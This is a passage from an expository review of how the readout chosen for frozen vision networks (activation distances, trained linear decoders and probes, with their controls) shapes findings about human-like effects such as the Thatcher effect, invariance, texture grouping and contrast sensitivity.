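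The test of overall shape used images of large shapes made of small ones, such as a circle of little squares. In the random network, changing the large shape moved the activations more than changing the small ones, as in people. Training on object categories reversed this. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to rely on local detail because ImageNet contains many similar categories, including 90 kinds of dog, but they did not test this by training a network on more distinct categories.

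In VGG-16, the Thatcher index was positive in the fourth and fifth groups of convolutional layers and the first fully connected layers, and weakly negative in the last two. In a version of VGG-16 trained to recognize faces, the index rose steadily with depth and stayed high, so experience with upright faces may keep the effect in the final layers.

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) retested the Thatcher effect with finer measurements. People rated how natural 140 faces looked in normal and altered versions, upright or inverted. Fukiage compared the drop in rating for each pair with the cosine distance between the two versions' activations in twelve frozen vision models, most of them newer than VGG-16. The median correlation was 0.66 for the five best vision models and 0.82 for the five best image generators, where the readout was the increase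 in each generator's own prediction error. One likely reason for the difference is that the distance between two faces is the same whichever one is altered, so it measures how much changed but not which face looks wrong.

### Measuring one unit at a time

An experimenter can also plot the activation of a single unit against a stimulus property, such as the angle of a grating. Neuroscientists call this a tuning curve. As a readout, it puts all the weight on that unit.

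Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, used such curves to sort units into types known from the eye and brain. A colour-opponent cell responds above its baseline to some hues and below it to others. Harris and colleagues tested each unit for this pattern with 360 hues, using its activation for a black image as the baseline. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way, using gratings, and called a unit double opponent if it passed both tests.

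The networks were small models of the retina and visual cortex, trained on ten object categories. In some, the second layer had very few filters, a bottleneck modeled on the optic nerve. With the tightest bottlenecks, nearly every unit in that layer was double opponent, while most units in the next layer were not opponent at all. Networks with random initial weights had no opponent units. Randomly swapping the red, green and blue channels of each training image removed most colour opponency but left spatial opponency in place. The classification has no margin of error, so a unit counts as opponent even if its activation drops only slightly below the baseline.

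A unit can also match a neuron for an uninteresting reason. In the higher visual areas of monkeys, a neuron's response to two objects together is roughly the average of its responses to each alone. Jacob and colleagues found that units in the random VGG-16 did this perfectly, because every image produced almost the same activations (the correlation between images was 0.98). A unit therefore responded to two objects together much as it did to either one alone, which made its response match the average.

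Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured how well single units tolerate changes in their preferred stimulus. For each unit they set a threshold that about 1% of random inputs exceed, and said that the unit "fires" above it. They then found the inputs that activate the unit most, transformed them slightly, and counted how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is

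S = (firing rate for transformed versions) / (firing rate for random inputs)

A unit that still fires for 30% of the transformed versions scores 30, and the maximum is about 100. The transformed versions were shifted or rotated gratings, or images from natural videos up to five frames before or after the unit's preferred image.

In a two-layer convolutional network trained without labels, the average score for shifted gratings rose from 68.7 in the first layer to 95.3 in the second. For videos of objects rotating in depth, it rose from 10.7 to 19.3. Stacked autoencoders without convolution, which learn to reconstruct their input, improved only modestly with depth.

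Goodfellow and colleagues averaged only the top-scoring 20% of units when they compared autoencoders at different depths. They argued that a network might use one group of units for an object's orientation, another for its position and a third for its identity. Such a representation would be very useful, but averaging over all units would penalize it because the orientation units should respond to rotation. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the test assumes such specialized units exist. A population can represent identity reliably even if every unit's activation changes when the object turns.

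Later studies disagree about how invariance changes with depth. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes work on rotated, rescaled and flipped images in which invariance peaked in the middle layers. *SEIS* (2026), which compares whole layers, found that invariance was low in the middle of ResNet-101 and slightly higher at the output. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that tolerance to changes in an object's appearance falls from lower to higher layers in fourteen convolutional networks but rises along the human visual system. The studies used different networks and transformations as well as different measures, so the readout is only one possible cause of the disagreement.

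### Distances between summary statistics

Ordinary distances compare activations position by position. This suits objects but not textures, because two patches of the same gravel look alike even though their pebbles are in different places. Suppose a filter that detects light stripes gives (1, 0, 1, 0) along a row of four positions. Shifting the stripes by one position gives (0, 1, 0, 1), and the Euclidean distance between the two patterns is 2, the largest possible for four units that are either 0 or 1. The sum of the squared activations is 2 for both images, so the distance between these sums is 0.

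The Gram matrix extends this idea to pairs of filters. For every pair, it sums the products of their activations across all positions, which records how often two features occur together but not where. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distances between Gram matrices group textures as people do. The study used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy", and calculated Gram matrices in five layers of each of twelve networks. A clustering algorithm then divided the images into 47 groups by Euclidean distance, without using the human labels.

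In the best layers, knowing an image's group supplied about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify which of the human classes it belonged to. Networks with higher Brain-Score results did no better than others (r = −0.13 for the average score). With only twelve networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relation.

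De Paolis and colleagues conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that networks trained on objects do not capture. The clustering result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because their readout gives every entry of the Gram matrix the same weight, and a texture's class might depend on a small subset of entries. The missing 2.8 bits could still be present in the matrices, or in the activations used to calculate them.

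### Equal weights and uniform noise

A plain distance counts a change of 1 as equally important in every unit. This is the best rule only under special conditions. If an image change shifts the mean of unit i by Δᵢ, and the units have independent normal noise with standard deviations σᵢ, an ideal observer (the decision rule that makes the best possible use of the information) achieves

d′ = √Σ(Δᵢ/σᵢ)²

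When all the σᵢ are equal, d′ is the Euclidean distance divided by σ, so both measures give image changes the same order. The order can reverse when the σᵢ differ, as they do for the earlier pair of a quiet unit (σ = 0.1) and a noisy one (σ = 1). An image change that shifts only the quiet unit by 0.5 has a d′ of 5. One that shifts only the noisy unit by 1 has a d′ of 1, but twice the Euclidean distance.

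A frozen network has no noise of its own, so the researcher has to supply the σᵢ, even for measures such as Fisher information that weight each change by the noise. In Dekel's study, the noise came from the images, and the method averaged it out before taking differences. A unit that rises by 2 for half of the noise patterns and falls by 2 for the other half therefore counts as unchanged.

Even without noise, a unit's scale is partly arbitrary. In a network with rectification, dividing the weights and bias leading into a unit by 10 and multiplying the weights leading out of it by 10 makes its activations ten times smaller but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Doing this to the first unit in the four-unit example reduces P's Euclidean distance from the reference from 3 to 0.3 and Q's from 2 to about 1.7, so P becomes the closer match instead of Q. Dividing each unit's activations by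 their spread over many images would remove this problem, but a unit that matters little to the task would then count as much as one that matters a great deal.

Researchers often check whether their results hold under a different distance metric. Dekel's figure of 60% became 62% with a Euclidean measure, and Jacob and colleagues report similar results for other distances. These checks suggest that the results do not depend much on the metric, but they do not test the assumption that all units should be weighted equally, because each of these formulas makes it. A direct test would vary the weights while keeping the metric fixed.

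Some of the studies weight units unequally. Dekel averaged within layers before averaging across them. VGG-19's first convolutional layer has about 3.2 million units and its last layer has 1,000, so one unit in the last layer counted as much as about 3,200 in the first. For the effect of parts changing size together, Jacob and colleagues used only the 7% of cases in which the sizes of the two parts interacted most strongly, because only about 7% of monkey neurons had shown the effect. This selection did not determine the direction of the result, but the "yes" in the table applies to only a small minority of responses, and an average over the whole layer might have hidden the effect.

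### No fitted weights, but a choice of metric and layer

The best argument for distances is that they have no weights to fit, so a match with people cannot come from fitting weights to their choices. A decoder with thousands of weights, fitted to human choices, might reproduce those choices whatever the network had learned. Dekel did not compare the L1 measure with models fitted to the threshold data, on the grounds that the measure has "no explicit parameters". Jacob and colleagues similarly point out that it would be circular to train a network to show an effect and then find the effect.

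The researcher chooses the metric and the layer, and can do so after seeing the results. Jacob and colleagues obtained 37 sets of activations per image from VGG-16, so three metrics would give 111 possible readouts. This choice matters most when the finding is whether an index is positive. For example, VGG-16 shows the Thatcher effect in the fifth group of convolutional layers but not in the last layer. Using the last fully connected layer for every effect limits this choice. By that rule, four of the five networks lack the Thatcher effect, yet the paper's abstract lists it among the effects present after object training.

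VGG-19 explained 57% to 62% of the variance in Dekel's noise thresholds across changes in the metric, image size and range of noise levels. The choice of layers made more difference for ResNet-152, which explained 53% with all its layers and much more with only the early ones.

Fukiage picked the best layer of each vision model using the same human ratings used to score it. This deliberately favoured the vision models over the image generators, but the vision models still scored lower, so the selection cannot explain that result. Because of this selection, however, their correlation of 0.66 is probably higher than it would be for new faces. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the metric and layer on one set of images and keeping both fixed for a new set.

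## Experiments that train a decoder on internal activations

A trained decoder learns from examples how much weight to give each unit, whereas a plain distance weights all units equally. Researchers can therefore use a decoder to test a network on tasks it never learned. Some have used them to measure contrast sensitivity, and others to find out whether networks that classify by texture still encode shape. However, a good score may be due more to the decoder than to the network.

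### Fitting and testing a decoder

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a network's third layer distinguishes gratings that tilt left from gratings that tilt right. They generate a few thousand gratings at different contrasts, pass them through the frozen network, and save the third layer's activations along with the correct answers. They then train a decoder on some of these examples and test it on the rest. Plotting the decoder's test accuracy against contrast gives a psychometric function, from which the researcher can estimate a threshold.

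A common decoder is logistic regression. If unit i has activation aᵢ and the decoder gives it the weight wᵢ, the probability of the answer "right" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σwᵢaᵢ

The constant b shifts the decoder toward one answer. When z is 0, p is 50%, and when z is 2, p is 88%. Fitting the decoder means finding the weights and b that make the correct training answers as probable as possible. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the version for many categories, in which each category has its own weights and softmax converts the sums into probabilities. They compared these decoders to thermometers placed throughout a network. The linear support vector machine (SVM) is another common choice. It also uses a weighted sum but picks the weights that leave the widest gap between two groups of examples.

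A linear decoder works only if weighted sums of the activations can separate the answers. Suppose one unit's activation equals the contrast of a grating on the left, and another's equals the contrast of a grating on the right. Weights of 1 and −1 are enough to decide which grating has more contrast. But no pair of weights can decide whether the two contrasts are equal, because the "different" cases lie on both sides of the "equal" ones. A linear decoder would fail at this task even though the two activations determine the answer.

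A decoder needs to be tested on new images because a layer often has more units than the researcher has images. With d units, a linear decoder can generally split d + 1 images into any two groups, including random ones. Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training images is therefore uninformative if the layer has 100,000 units. To keep decoders small, researchers often use a random subset of the units or average each feature map over all its positions.

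The researcher also chooses which stimulus strengths to train the decoder on. If it is trained only on high-contrast gratings, its weights may work badly at low contrast. The threshold will then be higher than for a decoder trained on the full range, even though the network is the same.

### Why success proves less than it seems

A stimulus property S, such as tilt, can affect a layer's activations H only through the image X. For any chain S → X → H, the data-processing inequality states that

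I(S; H) ≤ I(S; X)

where I is mutual information. No layer can hold more information about the tilt than the pixels do. With unlimited complexity and unlimited examples, a decoder would do at least as well on the pixels as on any layer, and a ranking of layers by such a decoder would put the input first, perhaps tied with others. Differences in favour of later layers appear only because researchers limit the decoder.

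Alain and Bengio found nearly the reverse ranking with linear decoders. In ResNet-50, the error rate for naming ImageNet categories was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later layers do hold the information in a more usable format, but their method exaggerates the difference because they averaged each channel over all positions. At the input, this leaves only the average red, green and blue, from which no decoder could name a thousand categories, while after the last block it leaves 2,048 numbers per image.

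A decoder can work well on a network that has learned nothing. The same researchers found that, in a small network for handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights lowered the decoder's error from 8% to 2%. Most of that gain came from the first rectification step.

### Controls

Experimenters can test what the trained network contributes by fitting the same decoder to an untrained copy of the network and to the raw pixels. If the decoder does no better on the trained network's activations than on the untrained copy's, the architecture alone explains the result. If it does no better than on the pixels, the task is too easy to reveal anything about the network.

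Neither comparison measures how much the decoder can learn by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained decoders to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In the control task, every word got a random label from the same set and kept it wherever it appeared, so a decoder could succeed only by memorizing which word had which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

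| Decoder | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three decoders look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorize almost anything. Limiting its capacity by shrinking its hidden layer raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. The control also changed how ELMo's first two layers compared. The first had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

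An equivalent for vision would give each of a few hundred objects a random label and test the decoder on new views of the same objects. Shuffling the labels of individual images is a different control. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of networks that process sequences of symbols, shuffled labels across sequences. Decoders trained on the shuffled labels stayed at the baseline (50% for a task with two answers), while those trained on the real labels were nearly perfect. A result like this makes it unlikely that answers leaked from the training data into the test. It is a weak check on memorization, though, because a decoder that memorizes shuffled labels still does no better than the baseline on new examples.

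Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the decoder's capacity. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially. A layer that makes individual words easy to tell apart will therefore get a low selectivity score even if it also encodes grammar very well. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), oversimplifies when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

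Transfer is a more direct test of whether the decoder has learned the intended property. If a decoder trained to read tilt from gratings with one range of stripe widths still works on gratings with other widths, it probably does not depend on details of particular images. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the layer may encode the property in both sets of images but in different formats.

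None of these controls shows that the network uses the information the decoder finds. Showing that requires an intervention on the activations, such as the token swaps in transformers that count objects. However, *Refit the Probe* argues that removing the one direction in activation space that a decoder relies on, and seeing no change in the network's behaviour, does not show that the network can do without the information. Other directions may carry the same information, and a newly fitted decoder could find it there.

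### What practice changes

People get better at judging small tilts with practice. Either the visual system represents the tilts better, or the decision stage learns to use an unchanged representation better. Researchers can test these explanations directly in a network by fitting new decoders to its layers before and after practice.

Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025), in *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, added a linear decision layer to the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. The network received a reference grating and a target tilted by 1°, produced one number for each, and passed the difference through the logistic function above to decide whether the tilt was clockwise. Cheng and colleagues first trained it on the task with clean, full-contrast images, then with ten contrasts combined with eight levels of image noise. They trained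 40 networks in this way, ten for each of four reference orientations.

After practice, newly fitted linear decoders were more accurate in layers 3 to 5, with no significant change in layers 1 and 2. The improvement therefore cannot lie entirely in the decision weights. To find its source, the researchers calculated linear Fisher information, which for a 1° difference equals the squared d′ of the best linear readout. Responses varied less from trial to trial in all five layers, so the responses to the two gratings overlapped less. The distance between the average responses did not grow significantly in any layer, so measuring only that Euclidean distance would have shown no benefit from practice.

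Cheng and colleagues applied the same analysis to brain scans of 22 people who practised judging the direction of motion, and to recordings from two monkeys that learned to compare contrasts. In both cases decoding improved and variability fell, but the distance between average responses did not change significantly.

This does not settle how much the decision weights contribute. Training adjusted the convolutional layers and the decision layer together, so some change in the representation was to be expected. The study did not test a network in which only the decision layer was trained and the convolutional layers stayed frozen, and such a network might have improved almost as much or hardly at all.

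The network's own psychometric functions plot the average probability it assigned to the correct answer, not the share of trials on which it chose correctly. A network that assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on every trial scores 60% by this measure, though it would score 100% if it always picked the more probable answer. The researchers defined the contrast threshold as the contrast at which this measure reached 55% before practice and 70% after it. The thresholds fell despite the stricter criterion, so the improvement is real, but the size of the drop cannot be interpreted.

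### Which layer matches a rat

Researchers can also use decoders on successive layers to measure how difficult a task is. If a linear decoder succeeds on an early layer, the task needs little processing. Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, used VGG-16 this way to judge how advanced rat vision is.

In one experiment, rats learned to distinguish two objects in views that varied in either size or rotation. They then classified new combinations of size and rotation with about 70% accuracy. Muratore and colleagues fitted a linear SVM to each layer of VGG-16 using the rats' training views and tested it on the new combinations. Decoding accuracy was near chance in the first few layers, passed the rats' accuracy between layers 6 and 8, and reached about 90% in the deepest layers.

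They gave more weight to the pattern of accuracy across views than to overall accuracy, because rats make occasional errors even on easy images. The correlation between the network's pattern and the rats' peaked at about 0.8 between layers 7 and 10. In another experiment, masks with random holes covered much of the object, and the rats' accuracy fell only slightly. Only VGG-16's final, fully connected layers matched the rats' accuracy on these images.

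In control tests, an untrained VGG-16 matched the rats' pattern for size and rotation just as well (0.8), but only in its deepest convolutional layers, and it never matched their accuracy on masked objects. An untrained network with the same number of layers and weights but no convolution or pooling failed at both. VGG-16's architecture is therefore enough to explain the tolerance to size and rotation, while the tolerance to masks requires training. The best-matching layer also changed when the researchers used a VGG-16 trained on blurred photographs, so a layer's number is only a rough measure of complexity. Simulations in which the right layer is known (model recovery) could test whether this method would pick it.

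Preparing the images differently changed the conclusion more than any change of decoder. Vinken and Op de Beeck had earlier reported that VGG-16's first layer already outperformed the rats, which suggested that the task was trivial. Muratore and colleagues added blur and noise to match the rats' eyesight, and shifts and rotations to match their head movements. When they left these out, the first layer again beat the rats' average, but no layer reproduced the rats' pattern across views.

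When the SVM decoders were trained without masked objects, they labeled nearly every masked image as the same object, whichever object it showed. Adding masked objects to the training set fixed this. The comparison with the rats remains fair because the rats had also received feedback on masked objects.

In another test, decoders learned to separate a three-lobed object from other objects, without being trained on outlines. They then classified distorted versions of the object, both as solid shapes and as outlines. Rats accepted about 20% of the distorted versions as the original object in either format. Decoders on layers 10 and 11 accepted fewer than 20% of the solid shapes but about 80% of the outlines. The two rates converged on the rats' 20% only in the last few layers. The middle layers may still contain information about the shape of the outlines, since a decoder trained on outlines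 might have recovered it.

Muratore and colleagues also used the masks to map which parts of an object led to a correct answer. Rats relied on the tips of the lobes from every viewpoint, while the SVMs relied on parts that changed with the view. Muratore and colleagues conclude that rats use more invariant strategies than VGG-16 does. But the maps from the SVMs reflect both VGG-16 and the decoder, and another decoder on the same layer could weight other features and produce different maps.

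### Models with equal scores on neurons

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy in predicting the activity of real neurons is enough to evaluate a network. The researchers trained eight models to predict activity in the primary visual cortex of three freely moving mice from video of what the animals saw. Each model used a different convolutional network to summarize each frame in 108 numbers, followed by the same 512-unit recurrent layer to combine successive frames. They then froze the models and fitted linear decoders for three tasks: sorting gratings into eight orientations, detecting a briefly flashed pattern, and judging which way a cloud of dots moved.

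Detection accuracy rose with contrast in all eight models, as in a normal psychometric function. Models that predicted neural responses better also tended to allow more accurate decoding. The correlation was 0.88 for the contrast task, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not statistically significant with only eight models.

Two of the models predicted the neurons about equally well (correlations of 0.527 and 0.533) and did equally well on contrast. On orientation, their decoders scored 78% and 61%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The test gratings differed from the training ones in contrast, noise, blur and stripe width, so the decoders had to generalize. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the weaker model's runs varied by about 9 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Lima and colleagues do not report decoders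 on pixels or on untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the orientation information comes from learning to predict neurons and how much any convolutional network would provide.

Motion decoding was close to chance in most models, and the readout may be the cause. The dots moved for 80 frames, which the researchers divided into 16 groups of five. The decoder used only the state of the recurrent layer after the final group. If the layer resets before each group, as the description suggests, the decoder had evidence from only five of the 80 frames. Combining all 16 states might have given much better results.

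### Averaging over positions

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that a readout can hide information. The three frozen encoders tested (SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and CLIP) are vision transformers, so the figures do not carry over directly to convolutional networks. But studies of convolutional networks, including those by Alain and Bengio and by Cheng and colleagues, also commonly average over positions.

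Each image in the main task contained one target, a circle or triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these shared the target's colour and others its shape, but none had both. The decoder had to identify the target's combination of colour and shape. The researchers then edited the image to change the correct answer, and counted the original and edited images as a correct pair only if the decoder was right on both.

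The global readouts used either the average of all patch tokens or the encoder's summary of the image. The localized ("foveated") readout learned a single query vector and gave more weight to tokens that resembled it. A third readout averaged only the tokens at the target's true location, which the researchers supplied. The table gives the range of paired accuracy across the three encoders, each with a linear and a nonlinear decoder.

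| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only | Colours in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |
| Global | 2.2–8.7% | 31–71% | 0.9–4.3% |
| Localized | 93.5–99.2% | 94–98% | 16–25% |
| True location supplied | 99.3–99.9% | 97–100% | 29–38% |

Nonlinear decoders barely improved the global readouts on the main task, so a lack of decoder capacity was not the problem. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the problem to dilution. If an edit changes M of N tokens, the average moves only M/N as far as those tokens do. SigLIP has 729 tokens and a target covers about nine of them, so the average moves about 1/81 as far. Changes to the other objects move it a great deal.

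The near-chance scores are also partly due to how the researchers edited the images. They swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which left the total number of each colour and shape unchanged. A decoder that relies on these totals gives the same answer before and after the edit, so it can never get both right. On single images, SigLIP's global readouts scored between 40% and 66%, compared with 17% for guessing. In the shape-only task, the edit did change the totals, and the global readouts beat chance in every case.

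The localized readout solves part of the task itself, because it selects the target's location, which the encoder did not do. With the location supplied, even a linear decoder was right on more than 99% of pairs, so the combination of colour and shape must be available in the target's tokens. This result does not show that the encoder computed the combination, because a decoder given the raw pixels at the target's location might also recognize a red circle, and the comparison did not include such a decoder.

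### How much of the work the decoder does

A good biological argument for training readouts is that brains also learn to use their signals. The rats in these experiments needed training before they could answer, and a person who has never judged 1° tilts improves with practice. Comparing a trained animal with a network whose readout has not been trained on the task would put the network at an unfair disadvantage. Muratore and colleagues also argue that a linear readout is too simple to add advanced processing.

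Hewitt and Liang's results weaken that last point, since their linear decoder got 71% of random labels right. The resemblance to animal learning is also loose, because a decoder can take input from 100,000 units at once and receives the correct answer for every training image. When researchers fit a new decoder to each of VGG-16's 16 layers, they create 16 observers, none of which has to use its layer the way VGG-16 does.

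Researchers can measure how much the decoder matters by varying it and its training. In Muratore and colleagues' study, decoders with 5,000 units per layer did nearly as well as those with 100,000. Lima and colleagues fitted orientation decoders to between 25 and 20,000 gratings and found accuracy well above chance even with very few. A decoder trained on so few examples has little opportunity to memorize them, so the orientation information must be easy to extract from the models' activations. But accuracy still depended on the number of examples, and so would any threshold derived from it. On average, a fitted linear decoder does no better on new images than the best possible linear rule, so its threshold tends to underestimate what the layer can support. If the decoder performs worse than people, the cause may be too few training examples.

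## Contrast sensitivity measured with different readouts

Researchers have measured networks' contrast sensitivity by using trained classifiers, by computing distances between activations, and by asking models whether a pattern is visible. The human data are well established, so contrast sensitivity is a good case for checking how much a result depends on the readout.

### The human curve

The standard stimulus is a grating whose luminance rises and falls smoothly across the image. Its contrast is

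c = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest luminance. Stripes that alternate between 101 and 99 candelas per square metre have a contrast of 0.01. If an observer can only just detect them, the threshold is 0.01 and the sensitivity is 1/0.01, or 100. Spatial frequency describes how fine the stripes are, in cycles (one light and one dark stripe) per degree of visual angle. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency.

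For grey gratings, the human curve is band-pass, peaking between about 2 and 4 cycles per degree and falling on both sides. Vision scientists link the fall for coarse stripes to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress each other and make vision less sensitive to gradual changes in lighting. Fine stripes are hard to see partly because the eye's optics blur them. When the stripes differ only in colour, such as red and green of equal luminance, the curve is low-pass, so sensitivity is highest for coarse stripes and falls as they get finer.

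Many laboratories have measured these curves with consistent results. One formula for predicting human thresholds, castleCSF, combines data from 18 studies.

The readout can change the shape of a network's contrast sensitivity curve as well as its height. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations grow in proportion to contrast. At full contrast, gratings of 1, 4 and 16 cycles per degree raise the first unit's activation by 8, 4 and 1, and the second unit's by 1, 6 and 2. The researcher counts a grating as detected when the readout changes by 0.1, so sensitivity is ten times the readout's change at full contrast.

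| Readout | Sensitivity at 1 cycle per degree | At 4 | At 16 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both units | 90 | 100 | 30 | Weakly band-pass |
| Euclidean distance | 81 | 72 | 22 | Low-pass |
| Second unit only | 10 | 60 | 20 | Strongly band-pass |

Two of these readouts give the layer a band-pass curve, as in people, and the Euclidean distance does not.

### A trained classifier and a plain distance

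In *Contrast Sensitivity Function in Deep Networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) froze networks that had learned various visual tasks and trained a linear classifier on their activations to pick the higher-contrast of two natural photographs. They then tested this readout on gratings to find a threshold at each spatial frequency. Like human curves, the resulting sensitivity curves were band-pass for luminance and low-pass for colour. The resemblance was closest in networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise from images. The depth at which a human-like curve appeared varied with the architecture.

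In *Contrast sensitivity functions in autoencoders*, Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) measured the contrast sensitivity of small convolutional networks that output a processed version of an input image. Networks trained to remove blur and noise developed human-like curves, but networks trained only to reproduce their input through a bottleneck did not. Deeper networks removed blur and noise better but had less human-like curves. A later paper co-authored by Li, *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Camara and colleagues, 2026), describes the 2022 readout as a Euclidean distance between responses.

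Both studies found human-like contrast sensitivity curves in networks trained to clean up images. This agreement is useful evidence because only one of the readouts had fitted weights. But the studies also used different networks, so they cannot show how much the readout would change any one network's curve.

### The angle between activation patterns

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics...*, object that a classifier trained to compare contrast introduces its own bias. They do not explain how, but the choice of training images is one possible source. Natural photographs have much more contrast in their coarse patterns than in their fine detail. A classifier trained on them might give little weight to units that respond to fine stripes, and would then have a high threshold for those stripes even if the network encodes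 them well. Comparing a classifier trained on photographs with one trained on gratings of equal contrast at every frequency would show how large this effect is.

The objection is raised against both Li and colleagues and Akbarinia and colleagues, but Li's study used distances. Akbarinia and colleagues may have biased the curve by training a classifier, but they did not train it on human thresholds or fit its weights to make the curve look human.

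Cai and colleagues used an untrained readout, the angle between the activation patterns for a test image and a reference image:

S = (1/π) arccos[ F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖) ]

F_T and F_R are the encoder's output activations for the two images, each written as a list of numbers. The fraction is the same as in the cosine distance formula, written in shorter notation, so S, like cosine distance, is 0 when F_T and F_R differ only in overall scale.

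They chose this formula after trying several distance measures, including L1 and Euclidean, because it gave the results "most consistent with the psychophysical data". They therefore chose this readout, too, partly for its fit to the human data, which makes the poor matches they found more convincing and the good matches somewhat less so.

The study covered 43 encoders, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. For comparison, it also included ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality metric designed to model human low-level vision, and a "No Encoder" condition, which presumably applies the formula directly to the images. The encoders received unrounded pixel values because rounding to the usual 256 levels can cause errors larger than the faintest contrast people can detect.

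The nine tests were:

- detection of grey stripes, grey noise, red–green stripes and yellow–violet stripes at different spatial frequencies
- detection of grey stripes at different luminances and in patches of different sizes
- detection of a striped patch on top of other stripes or on top of noise (masking)
- matching the apparent contrast of clearly visible gratings with different spatial frequencies

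The detection tests scored each encoder without calculating its threshold. The researchers took 20 points along the human threshold curve and, at each point, ten contrasts from half to twice the human threshold. The score is the rank correlation between S and the contrast as a multiple of the human threshold. It reaches 1 if S depends only on that multiple, whatever the stripe width. The masking tests used the same method at the points where people had been measured. For contrast matching, the score is the size of the error, so lower is better.

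None of the encoders examined in detail followed the human contrast sensitivity function. DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, was roughly band-pass for grey patterns. The encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion was too, but it lost far more sensitivity to coarse stripes than people do. OpenCLIP and SAM-2, a model that outlines objects, responded inconsistently across frequencies. The encoders responded less regularly to coloured stripes and, unlike people, were not more sensitive to coarse patterns.

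### What the images do without a network

The "No Encoder" condition is a useful control. The table compares it with the 43 encoders, using the scores that Cai and colleagues published. The values in every row but the last are correlations.

| Test | No encoder | Best encoder | Encoders that beat no encoder | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey stripes | 0.47 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Grey noise | 0.46 | 0.66 | 17 | 0.78 |
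| Red–green stripes | 0.52 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Yellow–violet stripes | 0.66 | 0.81 | 9 | 0.93 |
| Luminance | 0.42 | 0.63 | 32 | 0.90 |
| Patch size | 0.90 | 0.97 | 21 | 0.89 |
| Masking by stripes | 0.51 | 0.95 | 17 | 0.74 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.98 | 24 | 0.76 |
| Contrast matching (error) | 0.266 | 0.260 | 1 | 0.260 |

A short calculation shows what to expect from the images alone. For a grating with contrast c that covers whole cycles, the angle between its pixel values and those of a plain grey image gives

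S = (1/π) arctan(c/√2)

This formula does not include spatial frequency. Converting luminance to standard pixel values changes the numbers but affects all stripe widths equally. The raw images therefore have a flat sensitivity curve, as would an ideal observer limited only by equal noise in every pixel.

A system with no preference for any stripe width would therefore score roughly 0.47 for grey stripes. With this readout, 34 of the 43 encoders scored lower. They included all nine ResNet and ConvNeXt encoders, the standard convolutional networks in the set, which scored between 0.34 and 0.46 and so matched the human curve less well than a flat line did.

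The same calculation weakens the evidence for contrast constancy, the human tendency to see clearly visible gratings of equal contrast as equally strong, whatever their stripe width. Cai and colleagues report that only DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly follow the human pattern in the matching test. But raw images have constancy at every contrast, and only one encoder, a DINOv2 model, had a smaller error than the raw images. An encoder may therefore pass this test by preserving a property of the pixels, without learning any invariance. A more demanding test is whether an encoder reproduces the human change from a band-pass curve at low contrast to a flat one at high contrast. Dekel found this change in VGG-19's late layers with an L1 measure.

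The encoders clearly add something on tests of masking, the effect in which people find a pattern harder to detect on top of a similar pattern. Subtracting one raw image from the other would not show this effect, because the difference is the added pattern, whatever lies underneath. All eight DINOv2 models scored higher than the raw images on both masking tests, at 0.72 to 0.95 for stripes and 0.80 to 0.98 for noise. The angle formula alone cannot explain this, since the "No Encoder" condition used the same formula. Cai and colleagues suggest that training may favour human-like masking over human-like detection because natural photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds. They did not vary the training images to test this.

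The encoders' sensitivity also fell in dim images, faster than human sensitivity does. This may come from the standard pixel format and from training photographs that contain little information in dark areas.

### Where to read and how

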